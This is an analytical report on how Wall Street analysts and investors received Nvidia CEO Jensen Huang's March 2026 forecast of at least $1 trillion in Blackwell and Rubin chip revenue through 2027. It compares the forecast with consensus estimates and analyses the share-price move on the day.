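# How investors and analysts received Nvidia's $1 trillion forecast of March 2026

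## What did Huang forecast, and where did Nvidia stand with investors?

Nvidia is an American company that designs most of the chips that run artificial intelligence. On March 16, 2026, at its GTC conference in San Jose, California, chief executive Jensen Huang said he could see at least $1 trillion of revenue from two families of those chips, Blackwell and Rubin, through the end of 2027. Analysts praised the forecast. Investors were less enthusiastic. The shares rose as much as 4.8% that day but closed only about 1.7% higher. Both responses are hard to judge partly because the figure is easy to misread. It covers three years of sales, one of which had already ended, and leaves out several other things Nvidia sells.

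### The company and its chips

Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993, and for years its main business was speeding up the graphics in video games. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does many simple calculations at once, which AI turned out to need too. AI work includes training, which means building a model from data, and inference, which means running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Nvidia has 90% of the market for AI chips by some estimates (Oreskovic, 2026, *The day tech stood still to watch the Jensen Huang show*).

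Less than a decade ago, Nvidia's annual revenue was under $10 billion. By November 2025 it was heading for roughly $203 billion, according to *Nvidia says it has ‘visibility to a half a trillion dollars’* (Heimer, 2025). About nine-tenths of that is data-center revenue, which comes from chips, networking and whole systems. Gaming, robotics and cars make up most of the rest.

Nvidia's customers are concentrated too. Huang said in the March keynote that 60% of the business came from the top five hyperscalers, the giant cloud and internet companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. The other 40%, he said, came from a mix of regional clouds, governments, industrial firms and other businesses.

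When Huang spoke, Nvidia was selling the Blackwell chip family, which had replaced Hopper. The next family was Rubin, which Huang had introduced at the 2025 conference as having about three times Blackwell's performance and being due in the second half of 2026, according to Manufacturing Dive (2025). Nvidia sells Rubin together with a new general-purpose processor (a CPU) named Vera, and calls the combination Vera Rubin. A stronger version, Rubin Ultra, is targeted for 2027, as Jon Peddie Research (2026) noted. Another family, Feynman, is expected in 2028, according to The Star's *Nvidia bets on AI inference as chip revenue opportunity hits $1 trillion* (2026). Because Nvidia releases new hardware this often, any forecast that covers two named families will eventually leave out part of what the company sells.

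### Guidance, consensus and visibility

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January and is numbered by the year in which it ends. Morningstar's *Nvidia*, a research note on the March forecast, treats fiscal 2027 as effectively calendar 2026, which makes fiscal 2028 roughly calendar 2027. Press reports often mix the two systems. For example, Heimer's article refers to Nvidia's third quarter of fiscal 2026 as the third quarter of 2025. Huang's $1 trillion forecast uses calendar years, while most analysts' forecasts for Nvidia use fiscal years.

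Guidance is a company's own formal forecast, usually for the next quarter. Analysts at banks and research firms file their own forecasts with data providers such as FactSet, Bloomberg and Visible Alpha, and the average is the consensus estimate. A share price already reflects investors' expectations, so good news tends to move it only when the news is better than they expected.

Nvidia's revenue guidance for the third quarter of fiscal 2026 was in line with expectations of about $54.5 billion. It still disappointed investors because some analysts had hoped for more than $56 billion, according to S&P Global (2025). Actual revenue for the quarter was $57 billion.

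"Visibility" is Nvidia's term for sales it expects with high confidence, whether or not the customer has signed anything. It is a looser term than guidance. In the March keynote, Huang described the earlier $500 billion figure as "very high confidence demand and purchase orders". A purchase order is a customer's commitment to buy. Demand without a purchase order is based on what customers have told Nvidia about their plans and on Nvidia's judgment of those plans.

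### The half-trillion forecast and the $5 trillion company

Huang had made a similar forecast less than five months earlier. On October 28, 2025, at a GTC conference in Washington, he said Nvidia was probably the first technology company to have visibility into half a trillion dollars, counting Blackwell and the early sales of Rubin through 2026. He called this "how much business is on the books", according to the transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025). He said it amounted to 20 million GPUs, compared with 4 million for Hopper over its whole life. The figure excluded China, where export controls and Chinese government restrictions had almost entirely shut Nvidia out. It also served as a rebuttal to worries about an AI bubble, which Huang dismissed during the same appearance, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Downplays AI Bubble Fears as He Enlists New Partners* (2025) reported.

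At one point in the speech, Huang also seemed to place the whole $500 billion in the next five quarters, although Nvidia had been shipping Blackwell chips for about a year. The technology site Wccftech reported Nvidia's correction, which said that the figure was the cumulative total for 2025 and 2026 and included networking products.

On November 19, in Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), finance chief Colette Kress gave the period as "from the start of this year through the end of calendar year 2026". She confirmed to an analyst that about $350 billion of the total was still to come, so Nvidia had already made some $150 billion of the sales. She also said the total could grow, citing new deals with Saudi Arabia and with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models.

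The stock market liked the October forecast. On October 29, the morning after the speech, the shares rose more than 3% in early trading and Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. This is its market value, the share price multiplied by the number of shares. Smith (2025), in *Nvidia is officially the world’s first $5 trillion company*, traced the climb:

| Market value | When Nvidia reached it |
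|---|---|
| about $400 billion | before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 |
| $1 trillion | June 2023 |
| $2 trillion | February 2024 |
| $3 trillion | June 2024 |
| $4 trillion | July 2025 |
| $5 trillion | October 29, 2025 |

The forecast was not the only reason for that last rise. President Trump had just said that he would discuss the Blackwell chip with China's president, Xi Jinping, and Smith attributes the rise partly to hopes of renewed sales in China.

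By the time of the March conference, Nvidia's value had fallen to $4.45 trillion, about 11% below the October milestone, though it was still the world's most valuable company. The shares fell over this period despite good results in November, when quarterly revenue and profit beat expectations, as did guidance for the next quarter, and the shares gained 5% in after-hours trading. Writing the morning after the March keynote, Oreskovic thought Nvidia had to answer how much longer the boom in building data centers could go on, and whether it could keep its hold on AI chips as customers' spending moved from training to inference, where its GPUs are less efficient. A large sales forecast is more informative about the boom than about competition, since a company can sell a trillion dollars' worth of chips in a growing market and still lose share.

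### "At least $1 trillion"

Huang gave the forecast about 52 minutes into a keynote of well over two hours. He reminded the audience of the $500 billion, joked that nobody looked impressed, and then said, according to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026), "I see through 2027. At least $1 trillion." A few sentences later he said "we are going to be short", apparently of supply, and added, "I am certain computing demand will be much higher than that."

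Huang dated the $500 billion forecast to "last year at this time", but he had given it in October 2025. Nvidia's *2026 Highlights* (2026), a slide deck about the conference, repeats the error with "One year ago". The shorter interval makes the new forecast look better, if anything, because Nvidia had added $500 billion to it in four and a half months.

Huang explained that inference had reached a turning point. Models that reason at length before answering need far more computing than chatbots that answer in one go, and so do agents, AI programs that carry out a task over many steps, such as writing and testing software. Huang estimated that the computing needed for AI work had grown about 10,000 times in two years and usage about 100 times, which together would mean a millionfold rise in demand.

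The millionfold figure was Huang's impression rather than a measurement. He called it "the feeling that we all have", and Nvidia's revenue had grown far less. That impression explains why he expected customers to keep buying, but he based the $1 trillion forecast on orders and customers' plans.

### What Huang counted

The forecast covers three years, starting in January 2025. The keynote sentence gives only an end date, but Nvidia's running account of the conference summarized the forecast as at least $1 trillion in revenue from 2025 through 2027 (Nvidia, 2026). The total includes the roughly $150 billion that Nvidia had taken in by November 2025 and everything it sold over the winter.

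The press described the $1 trillion in different terms. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reported it as revenue Huang expected, and described the October figure as "orders". On March 17 Huang told a press conference that the opportunity was "likely to be larger than $1 trillion", and Nellis and Cherney's *Nvidia sales opportunity for Blackwell, Rubin chips more than $1 trillion* (2026) reported it as a "revenue opportunity". Orders are commitments, whereas a company may or may not turn an opportunity into sales.

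Huang gave his most careful version of the forecast the same day, in a session with financial analysts. Constellation Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026) quotes him as claiming "high confidence, strong visibility, demand forecast, purchase orders" for the trillion. The figure therefore combined expected demand with orders, but he did not say how much customers had already ordered. That is perhaps the most useful thing he could have added for investors, because a downturn in AI spending would reach Nvidia's sales much sooner if most of the trillion was customers' plans rather than orders.

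The $1 trillion forecast covered three years and only part of Nvidia's product range, so it was not guidance, which Nvidia gives with its quarterly results for one quarter and the whole company. Stocktwits' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says $1 Trillion In Blackwell And Rubin Sales* (2026) reports that Huang told listeners Nvidia "already" had this much in sight with 21 months still to go. He evidently expected to add to the figure, as he had added to the October one.

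### What he left out

Morningstar's note and Huang's answers to the analysts give most of the exclusions between them:

- Products that use technology from Groq, a startup that designs chips for very fast inference. Nvidia licensed the technology in December 2025 and hired many of Groq's executives, at a cost that Oreskovic puts at $20 billion. Server racks combining Groq's chips with Nvidia's were due on sale in the second half of 2026.
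- Vera processors sold on their own. The trillion includes Vera chips only as part of a Vera Rubin system. Huang said in the keynote that stand-alone CPUs were "already for sure going to be a multi-billion-dollar business".
- Racks of storage and racks made up only of CPUs, which Nvidia sells to sit beside its AI systems.
- Hopper chips. Of the Hopper revenue that falls within the three years, most came in 2025, so the omission affects that year far more than the other two.
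- Rubin Ultra, which Morningstar expected in the second half of 2027.

Huang also named Feynman, though a family expected in 2028 falls outside the period in any case.

Huang drew the line there to keep the new figure comparable with October's, which had covered Blackwell and Rubin at a time when Nvidia was not selling Groq products or stand-alone CPUs. That is a fair reason, and the exclusions make the forecast a conservative guide to Nvidia's total sales. But Rubin Ultra, which is also excluded, arrives within the forecast period, and some customers who buy it will presumably buy fewer ordinary Rubin chips. Leaving it out could therefore make the last months of 2027 look weaker than Nvidia expected.

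Accounts conflict on whether the forecast includes networking equipment, which links thousands of chips together. Nellis and Cherney list Nvidia's range of networking chips among the exclusions. But according to Wccftech, Nvidia said in October that the $500 billion figure included networking products. Huang told analysts in March that he had kept to the earlier scope, and neither the exclusions he listed for them nor Morningstar's include networking. Nvidia's statements from those days do not settle the question, but networking sold as part of Blackwell and Rubin systems probably counts toward the $1 trillion, and Nellis and Cherney probably meant networking gear that customers buy separately.

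The forecast excluded Groq products, CPUs and storage, which could increase the opportunity by 25% to 50%, according to Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) GTC Financial Analyst Q&A summary* (2026). Applied to a trillion dollars, this would be another $250 billion to $500 billion. That amount does not belong in the forecast for 2027, because the percentages describe the size of a market that Nvidia hopes to sell into, with no date attached. Much of the estimate assumes that Groq's chips will eventually handle a quarter of all inference work, and in March 2026 the racks containing them had not yet gone on sale. Morningstar was suitably cautious, writing that the excluded products "might not be immaterial".

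### Why "doubling" misleads

Huang's $1 trillion forecast in March added one year and $500 billion to the $500 billion forecast from October. Oreskovic noticed on Huang's chart that both totals began in 2025, so the new forecast includes the old one and does not mean that demand doubled.

| | October 2025 forecast | March 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $500 billion | at least $1 trillion |
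| Calendar years covered | 2025 and 2026 | 2025, 2026 and 2027 |
| Time left to run when given | 14 months | 21 months |
| Average per year | $250 billion | $333 billion |

The amount forecast per year therefore rose by a third, which is a lot of money but far less than a doubling.

Investors would rather know how fast sales will grow each year, which a running total doesn't show. Heimer worked out from Kress's answers that Blackwell and Rubin would bring in about $300 billion in 2026, which leaves about $200 billion for 2025. (The 2025 figure is probably a little high, since Nvidia expected only about $203 billion in total revenue that year, including Hopper and gaming chips.) Subtracting $200 billion from the $1 trillion leaves $800 billion for 2026 and 2027 combined.

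The implied growth in 2027 then depends on how the $800 billion divides between the two years. If 2026 sales are $300 billion, as the October forecast implied, 2027 sales must be $500 billion, an increase of two-thirds. But Kress had already suggested that 2026 sales might be higher. If they reach $350 billion, that leaves $450 billion for 2027, and growth drops to 29%. If they reach $400 billion, 2027 has no growth at all. Huang said "at least", so these figures are minimums, and they leave out Rubin Ultra and the other excluded products. Even so, stronger sales in 2026 leave less of the trillion for 2027 and make growth that year look weaker. Constellation Research reported that Wall Street read the longer timeline as a sign of weaker growth than it had expected.

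## How far above Wall Street's expectations was $1 trillion?

Huang's forecast was about $35 billion, or just under 4%, above what analysts expected, by the closest comparison available. Adjusting for the products he left out probably raises the gap to between $50 billion and $70 billion. Published estimates of the gap ranged from about 3% to 20%, mostly because people compared different years or products.

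### The $456 billion estimate for 2027

The $1 trillion forecast is often compared with a consensus estimate of $456 billion for Nvidia's total revenue in 2027. That estimate can't be traced to a publisher or data provider, and it could refer to either calendar 2027 or fiscal 2028.

Other estimates suggest that $456 billion is about right. FactSet's consensus for data-center revenue alone in 2027 was about $443 billion, according to *Jensen Huang calls out "1 trillion"* (2026), an account by the Chinese news service Wallstreetcn that draws on MarketWatch. In fiscal 2026, Nvidia had total revenue of $215.9 billion, as AlphaStreet reports, and data-center revenue of $194 billion, according to NVIDIA's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), so about $22 billion came from everything else. Adding that to FactSet's figure gives $465 billion for 2027, 2% above $456 billion. The investment research firm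 I/O Fund quotes a somewhat higher consensus of $480 billion for fiscal 2028.

Using fiscal rather than calendar years makes little difference. Fiscal 2028 starts and ends about four weeks later than calendar 2027, so its revenue is slightly higher when sales are growing. In I/O Fund's figures, revenue rises by about $111 billion from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2028. At that pace, shifting the year by one month changes its revenue by roughly $9 billion, or 2%.

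Nvidia's $1 trillion forecast is more than twice the analysts' figure of $456 billion, but it covers three years of sales rather than one, and only two chip families rather than everything Nvidia sells. The longer period inflates the surprise far more than the narrower range of products reduces it.

### Three years of data-center sales

The best benchmark would be analysts' forecasts for Blackwell and Rubin alone, but the published ones are too few and too scattered to use. *Nvidia earnings preview* (Otto, 2026) reported 15 estimates of Blackwell revenue for the quarter that ended in January, ranging from $7.1 billion to $53.8 billion. The consensus for the full year was about $94 billion, although Nvidia had already sold about $150 billion of Blackwell and Rubin by November. Otto suggested that some analysts include Blackwell in their data-center estimate without listing it separately.

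The closest available comparison is data-center revenue, which 31 analysts had estimated for Visible Alpha. Their consensus for the three years of Huang's forecast was about $965 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal column by Dan Gallagher reposted by Low (2026) in *Why Nvidia's Stock Has Flatlined Since Its $1 Trillion Forecast*. Huang's figure was about $35 billion, or 3.6%, higher. Bank of America had a nearly identical figure to the consensus, about $970 billion, and called the trillion "basically in line" with it, as Wallstreetcn's *Wall Street Commentary GTC* (2026) reported. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research also thought the upside was not large compared with the consensus, and Ruben Roy of Stifel wrote that the forecast did more to validate expectations than to raise them.

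These totals can be checked year by year. Nvidia's data center business brought in $194 billion in fiscal 2026, and FactSet's consensus for 2027 was $443 billion. For the total to reach $965 billion to $970 billion, analysts must have expected about $330 billion in 2026. That fits with Visible Alpha's consensus for fiscal 2027, which rose from $311 billion on February 23, three weeks before the keynote, to $343.4 billion by May 14, according to Otto (2026).

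Part of that rise followed Nvidia's results on February 25. S&P Global's *Nvidia post earnings review* (2026) reported quarterly data-center revenue of $62.3 billion, against the $60.1 billion that analysts had expected. Nvidia also forecast $78 billion in total revenue for the following quarter. The gap therefore depends on the date of the estimates. With the February estimate for fiscal 2027, the three-year total is $948 billion and the gap is $52 billion. With the May estimate, the total is $980 billion and the gap is $20 billion. Estimates from just before the February results would have given a gap about 50% larger than the Journal's.

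### Why JPMorgan found a larger gap

JPMorgan calculated that the forecast implied at least $50 billion to $70 billion more data-center revenue over 2026 and 2027 than the consensus. In principle, leaving out 2025 should not change the gap in dollars, because that year was over and Nvidia and the analysts were using the same sales figures for it.

The $965 billion benchmark includes 2025 sales of Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which Huang's $1 trillion forecast excludes. Removing those sales from the benchmark would widen the gap by the same amount.

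Rallies' *Wells Fargo Sees 20% Upside to Nvidia's $1T Data Center Revenue*, an automated summary of a Wells Fargo note, allows a rough estimate of this effect. It mentions $840 billion in Blackwell and Rubin sales through 2027. The wording is ambiguous, but the number makes most sense as the part of the trillion that falls in 2026 and 2027. That would leave $160 billion for 2025, $34 billion less than Nvidia's data-center revenue that year. Visible Alpha's consensus for 2026 and 2027 was about $771 billion ($965 billion minus $194 billion). The $840 billion exceeds that by $69 billion, which is at the top of JPMorgan's range. The match could be a coincidence, but Hopper probably explains most of the difference between JPMorgan's gap and Visible Alpha's.

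JPMorgan's gap of $50 billion to $70 billion also looks bigger as a percentage of only the sales still to come. It is about 6.5% to 9% of that $771 billion.

James DePorre, a market commentator, reached a similar figure on the day of the keynote. *Nvidia's $1 Trillion Projection Is Surprisingly Bad News for Investors* (DePorre, 2026) put the upside at about 7%, which implies expectations of $935 billion and a gap of $65 billion. He gave no data source, so he may have adjusted for Hopper or used older estimates. JPMorgan presented nearly the same amount as upside that the market had yet to count, while DePorre called it a solid beat that fell well short of the headline.

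Other exclusions probably make the true gap larger. Analysts' data-center estimates for 2027 presumably cover every GPU that Nvidia will sell that year, including Rubin Ultra, which the $1 trillion forecast leaves out. They should also cover all of Nvidia's networking equipment, but Creative Strategies' *NVIDIA Is Expanding the AI Factory and Narrowing the Competitive Window* reports that the forecast excluded some of it. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein said more generally that total data-center revenue would have to exceed the figure for Blackwell and Rubin.

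Stand-alone Vera processors do not distort the gap, because they were missing from both Nvidia's $1 trillion forecast and, Bank of America believed, analysts' estimates. They could add to Nvidia's sales later.

### The 15% and 20% counts

By another count, Wall Street expected $835 billion, which would put Huang's forecast $165 billion, or about 20%, above expectations. This count almost certainly leaves out 2025. Without the $456 billion for 2027, it comes to $379 billion, close to the $369 billion that I/O Fund gives as the consensus for Nvidia's total revenue in fiscal 2027 (roughly calendar 2026). The $835 billion therefore appears to cover two years of revenue from all products, while Huang's forecast covers three years.

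Adding Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue of $215.9 billion brings the total to $1,051 billion, which puts Huang's $1 trillion 5% below expectations. But that total includes gaming and the other smaller businesses. If they stay at $22 billion a year, removing them leaves about $985 billion of data-center revenue, $15 billion less than the forecast. With both corrections, the count that had put the forecast furthest above expectations is within about 2% of Visible Alpha's.

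Confusion about the period the forecast covered was common. The market news site investingLive (2026) read the trillion as a two-year total, estimated fiscal 2027 revenue at $300 billion to $320 billion, and still called the figure "ambitious but plausible". On those numbers, Nvidia would need at least $680 billion in 2027, about 50% more than the $456 billion consensus. Futuriom's *How NVIDIA's GTC Hype Could Backfire* (2026) also called it a two-year number, and suggested that $400 billion in 2026 and $500 billion in 2027 could be rounded up to a trillion. Adding 2025 sales would bring that total to nearly $1.1 trillion.

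On March 27, Wells Fargo called Nvidia's $1 trillion forecast "conservative by a lot" and saw 15% to 20% upside to the consensus for 2026 and 2027. Those percentages describe the bank's own view of future sales, not how far Nvidia's forecast exceeded expectations. Barchart's *The Sky's Not the Limit and Neither Is $1 Trillion* (2026) applied them to the $1 trillion and arrived at $1.15 trillion to $1.2 trillion. Applying them to the two-year consensus of about $771 billion gives $887 billion to $925 billion. Adding 2025 brings the three-year total to roughly $1.08 trillion to $1.12 trillion, which is still bullish but well below Barchart's range.

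The table shows the main comparisons, with each gap measured from $1 trillion. The JPMorgan row gives a three-year total calculated from the bank's two-year gap.

| Source of the expectation | What it covers | Expected revenue | Gap | Gap as share of expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, in Wallstreetcn | Data centers, 2025–27 | $970 billion | $30 billion | 3% |
| Visible Alpha, in Low | Data centers, 2025–27 | $965 billion | $35 billion | 4% |
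| JPMorgan, in Wallstreetcn | Data centers, 2026–27, with 2025 added | $930–950 billion | $50–70 billion | 5–8% |
| DePorre | Not stated | about $935 billion | $65 billion | 7% |
| The $835 billion count | All products, apparently 2026–27 only | $835 billion | $165 billion | 20% |
| The same count with 2025 added | All products, 2025–27 | $1,051 billion | –$51 billion | –5% |
| The same count, data centers only | Data centers, 2025–27 | about $985 billion | $15 billion | 2% |

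Visible Alpha's figure is the soundest of these. It covers the right three years and the closest available range of products, it comes from a known data provider, and Bank of America's figure is almost the same. Its main flaw is that it includes Hopper and other products outside the $1 trillion forecast, which makes the surprise look too small. JPMorgan's range is a reasonable guide to the size of that error.

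Goldman Sachs does not fit easily into the table. Wallstreetcn's *Goldman Sachs Quick Commentary on Jensen Huang's GTC Speech* (2026) reports that the bank found the $1 trillion forecast consistent with its own estimates but far above the market's. The article gives no figure for the market's expectations, so Goldman may have had a lower consensus in mind, or it may have been more impressed by the same gap of about $50 billion.

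Even the best comparison measures the consensus against a figure that may not be a firm revenue forecast. Patrick Moorhead, who runs the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy, considered the $1 trillion more a projection of demand, Asianet Newsable reported. An investor who trusted Nvidia's view of demand would treat the $35 billion gap as a minimum, while one who doubted it could reasonably disregard the gap entirely.

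### How much of the increase belongs to 2027?

Another way to judge the forecast is to look only at the $500 billion that Huang added. If all of it fell in 2027, the year that the March forecast newly covered, it would be 10% more than the $456 billion that analysts expected from all of Nvidia's products that year, even though it comes from only two chip families.

But some of the increase almost certainly belongs to 2026. On its February earnings call, Nvidia said it expected revenue to grow from quarter to quarter throughout calendar 2026 and to exceed what the $500 billion forecast had included. By mid-March analysts were already expecting about $330 billion of data-center revenue for 2026, some $30 billion more than the October forecast had implied. The result for 2027 changes quickly as more of the new money moves into 2026:

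| Part of the extra $500 billion that falls in 2026 | Left for 2027 | Against $456 billion (all products) | Against $443 billion (data centers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $500 billion | +10% | +13% |
| $30 billion | $470 billion | +3% | +6% |
| $50 billion | $450 billion | –1% | +2% |
| $100 billion | $400 billion | –12% | –10% |

The $30 billion row is the most natural choice because it matches what analysts already expected for 2026. In that row, 2027 is about $27 billion above the data-center consensus, which is most of the $35 billion gap across all three years.

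The lower rows show sales falling short of the consensus in 2027, but stronger sales in 2026 more than make up for it. If $100 billion of the increase arrives in 2026, sales that year reach about $400 billion, some $70 billion above the consensus. Comparing totals for the full three years avoids the question of timing, because moving sales from one year to another leaves the total unchanged. But the total doesn't show which year the surprise belongs to, and investors who were mainly worried about 2027 had good reason to care about that.

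### Above the consensus, but slowing

Bloomberg wrote that $1 trillion through 2027 did not suggest a "stunning" acceleration in Nvidia's sales growth, according to Oninvest's *Nvidia predicted $1 trillion in AI chip revenue through 2027*. Morningstar thought the forecast implied "much more than" $500 billion of data-center revenue in fiscal 2028, which was above FactSet's consensus. Both assessments can be right, even though they sound like opposites.

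Morningstar's figure for 2027 is at the optimistic end of what the $1 trillion forecast supports. If $840 billion of the total falls in 2026 and 2027, and Nvidia brings in the expected $330 billion in 2026, $510 billion remains for 2027. To reach "much more" than $500 billion, Nvidia would also need sales of Rubin Ultra, Groq racks and the other products excluded from the forecast. Even $500 billion would be 13% above FactSet's $443 billion.

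Growth would still slow. Data-center revenue rose 68% in fiscal 2026, and analysts' estimate of about $330 billion for fiscal 2027 implied a rise of 70%. Reaching $500 billion the following year would take growth of 52%. That is much faster than the 34% the consensus implied, so an analyst could raise an estimate for 2027 after the keynote and still expect growth to slow. Bloomberg's judgment holds for any plausible split of the trillion between the two years.

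The surprise was also smaller than the one in October. According to Bank of America, Wall Street expected about $450 billion when Nvidia forecast $500 billion in October, so that forecast was about $50 billion, or 11%, above expectations. The March forecast was $30 billion, or 3%, above expectations by the bank's own numbers. Bank of America still thought that both forecasts validated the consensus in the same way.

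Some analysts expected the gap to widen as Nvidia took more orders. Chris Caso of Wolfe Research saw "pretty healthy upside" to the consensus for 2027 and considered the $1 trillion closer to a minimum than a maximum, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Wolfe Research* (2026). Nvidia told analysts it expected to keep adding orders for 2027 over the next six to nine months.

The consensus had been a poor guide to Nvidia's sales in any case. I/O Fund notes that analysts' revenue estimate for fiscal 2028 had risen from $294 billion to $480 billion in a year. By late August 2026 it had reached roughly $570 billion, according to *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026). In just over five months, analysts had raised their estimate for that one year by about $90 billion, more than even JPMorgan thought the March forecast had implied for two years.

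## How did the shares move after the announcement?

Huang's forecast in his March 16 keynote lifted Nvidia's shares by about 3% for a few minutes, but they then lost all of that gain. They closed that day up 1.65%, slightly less than they had been up before he gave the figure. They fell on each of the next four trading days, and by March 30 they were 10% below their March 16 close.

### March 16

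Nvidia had closed at $180.25 on Friday, March 13, according to Stock Alarm, a market-data service. By 10:42 on Monday morning, more than three hours before the keynote was due to start, the shares were up a little less than 2% (Kawa, 2026, *When Jensen Huang speaks, Nvidia usually falls*).

Nvidia's shares were at $183.50 when Huang reached the forecast, then rose to $188.88, the day's high, before starting to fall. Newsquawk's *Nvidia (NVDA) CEO Huang says last year saw about USD 500bln* (2026), an alert for traders, is stamped 19:10 on the headline and 19:20 on its note of the price reaction, so the shares had risen and started to fall within ten minutes. These are apparently London times, which would put the headline at 3:10 p.m. in New York, 50 minutes before the market closed. The shares closed at $183.22.

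| Moment | Share price | Change from March 13 close | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close on March 13 | $180.25 | – | $4.38 trillion |
| Just before the forecast | $183.50 | +1.8% | $4.46 trillion |
| Peak on March 16 | $188.88 | +4.8% | $4.59 trillion |
| Close on March 16 | $183.22 | +1.65% | $4.45 trillion |

The jump after the forecast added about $131 billion to Nvidia's market value, and the retreat removed about $138 billion. Both figures are based on the count of 24.3 billion shares in Trefis' *What Is Happening With NVIDIA Stock?* (2026).

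Press accounts usually describe a 4.8% jump of which the shares kept about a third. But 1.8 points of the 4.8% came before the forecast. The forecast itself added 2.9%, and the shares kept none of it, closing 28 cents below their price just before Huang gave the number. (Some reports also give a smaller gain for the day, such as 1.2% in The Star, probably because they used a price from shortly before the final trades.)

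Trading was busy but not exceptional. Investors traded 207.7 million shares, 18% more than the three-month average of 175.8 million, according to J2T's *Stock Market Today, March 16* (2026). Stock Alarm later counted 217.3 million. By comparison, investors traded 360.8 million on February 26, the day after Nvidia's quarterly results.

The keynote lasted two hours and 19 minutes, so the market closed before Huang had finished. The last part had no visible effect on the shares, which slipped 0.04% in after-hours trading, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Sees At Least $1T In Revenue Through 2027, Says Jensen Huang* (2026). UBS thought the new products were largely in line with expectations, according to Roshan's *Nvidia stock fails to rally after Huang's speech but analysts remain bullish* (2026).

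### Separating the forecast from the market

Most shares rose on March 16, so some of Nvidia's gain had nothing to do with Nvidia. Economists handle this problem with an event study, which uses market prices to measure what one event did to a company's value. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, gives the standard account. The analyst picks a period around the event, estimates how much the shares would have moved without it, and subtracts that from how much they did move:

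excess return = Nvidia's return − (beta × the market's return)

Beta is the number of percentage points the shares usually move when the market moves by one percentage point. A full event study estimates beta from trading before the event. It also adds a small constant for the shares' average daily drift, which makes little difference over a day or two.

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 1.01% to 6,699.38 on March 16, according to AP's *US stocks climb to their best day since the Iran war began* (2026). If Nvidia normally moves in step with the index (a beta of 1), its excess return was about 0.6 points, or about $28 billion. If it normally moves 1.6 times as much, the market alone would have produced a gain of 1.62%, and the excess was close to zero.

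Published betas are higher than 1.6. Stock Alarm put Nvidia's at 2.19 in May 2026, and Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* gave 2.25 later in the year. Both estimates include trading after the keynote, which a strict event study would leave out, but they suggest that 1.6 is low. If Nvidia's beta was 2.2, its shares did worse on March 16 than the market's rise would have predicted.

The next day the shares fell 0.7% while the S&P 500 rose another 0.26%, to 6,716.66, according to Barchart. Over the two days together, the excess return is negative with any of these betas:

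| Beta | Excess return, March 16 | Excess return, March 16–17 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +0.6 points | –0.3 points |
| 1.6 | 0.0 points | –1.1 points |
| 2.2 | –0.6 points | –1.9 points |

These one-day results are all too small to mean much. Nvidia's shares rose or fell by an average of 1.7% a day in the first ten trading days of March, so the day of the trillion-dollar forecast was ordinary for the share price, at least from close to close.

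Nvidia's relative performance also depends on which index it is compared with. Nvidia did more than any other company to lift the S&P 500 that day, so subtracting the index's rise also removes a little of Nvidia's own gain. Nvidia rose less than the PHLX Semiconductor Index of chip companies, which gained 2.0% according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026).

From just before the forecast to the close, the shares lost 0.15%, which is essentially no change. This is the most direct measure of the response. The full-day change also includes the morning's rise, which could have been anticipation of the keynote, and therefore part of the response, or just part of the general rally.

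### Why the jump faded

According to investingLive, the software that some funds use to scan the news and trade on it almost at once may have mistaken the $1 trillion for annual revenue. The speed of the reversal fits this explanation, but there is no direct evidence for it, such as trading records. Newsquawk's headline gave the period as "through 2027", which makes such a mistake less likely. A rise of 3% also looks small for that mistake, since $1 trillion in a single year would have been more than twice what analysts expected.

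Several commentators pointed to the war in Iran, the price of oil and the Federal Reserve's decision on interest rates, due that Wednesday. These are a poor explanation for what happened after 3:10 p.m. on March 16. Although Iran had nearly halted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, oil fell by about 5% that day, which gave the S&P 500 its biggest gain in five weeks. Traders saw virtually no chance of a rate cut, but investors already knew the date of the Fed's decision. DePorre noticed that the main indexes also spiked on Huang's announcement and then fell, but he thought the weakness had spread from Nvidia to the market. The war and oil may well have made buyers more cautious, and they explain the following two weeks much better.

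DePorre's main explanation was that the surprise was much smaller than the headline suggested, and the consensus estimates support this. The share move in October is also some evidence for it, since that surprise was larger and the shares rose the next morning, though partly on hopes of sales in China.

But even a small surprise should have left a small gain. A 2.9% rise was not obviously too much for a forecast 4% to 7% above the consensus, if investors believed it. The whole gain vanished, so they must either have expected more than the analysts' published estimates or have doubted the forecast.

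Nvidia's recent record suggests that expectations were indeed higher. Kawa found that investors had sold the shares after most of the company's major events in 2025 and 2026, and that on each of those days that the shares fell, they also did worse than the S&P 500. He attributed this to how high investors' hopes rise before any scheduled event. His explanation is more convincing than those offered after the close because he published it before the keynote. The clearest case came on February 26, less than three weeks before the keynote, when the shares fell 5.5% after Nvidia had reported better data-center sales than analysts expected.

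Some traders may also have had $190 in mind. White (2026), in *Nvidia (NVDA) Climbs After First Day of its GTC Conference*, observed that the shares had repeatedly stalled around that price that year, and the peak on March 16 was just below it. But the shares had closed as high as $195.56 in February, so $190 was not a strict limit.

Dow Jones' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Used To Be The Stock's Best Salesman* compares the 1.7% gain on the day of the 2026 keynote with the moves for earlier GTC conferences, which were gains of 3.12% in March 2024 and 3.15% in March 2025 and a 2% fall in October 2025. The comparison is of limited use because the earlier figures appear to be for the day after each conference ended. The shares rose on the morning after Huang's October speech, so the 2% fall must have come later. The March 2026 conference ended on Thursday the 19th, and the shares fell 3.3% the next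 day. Measured the same way, the 2026 result was the worst of the four, although the whole market was weak that day.

### Suppliers and rivals

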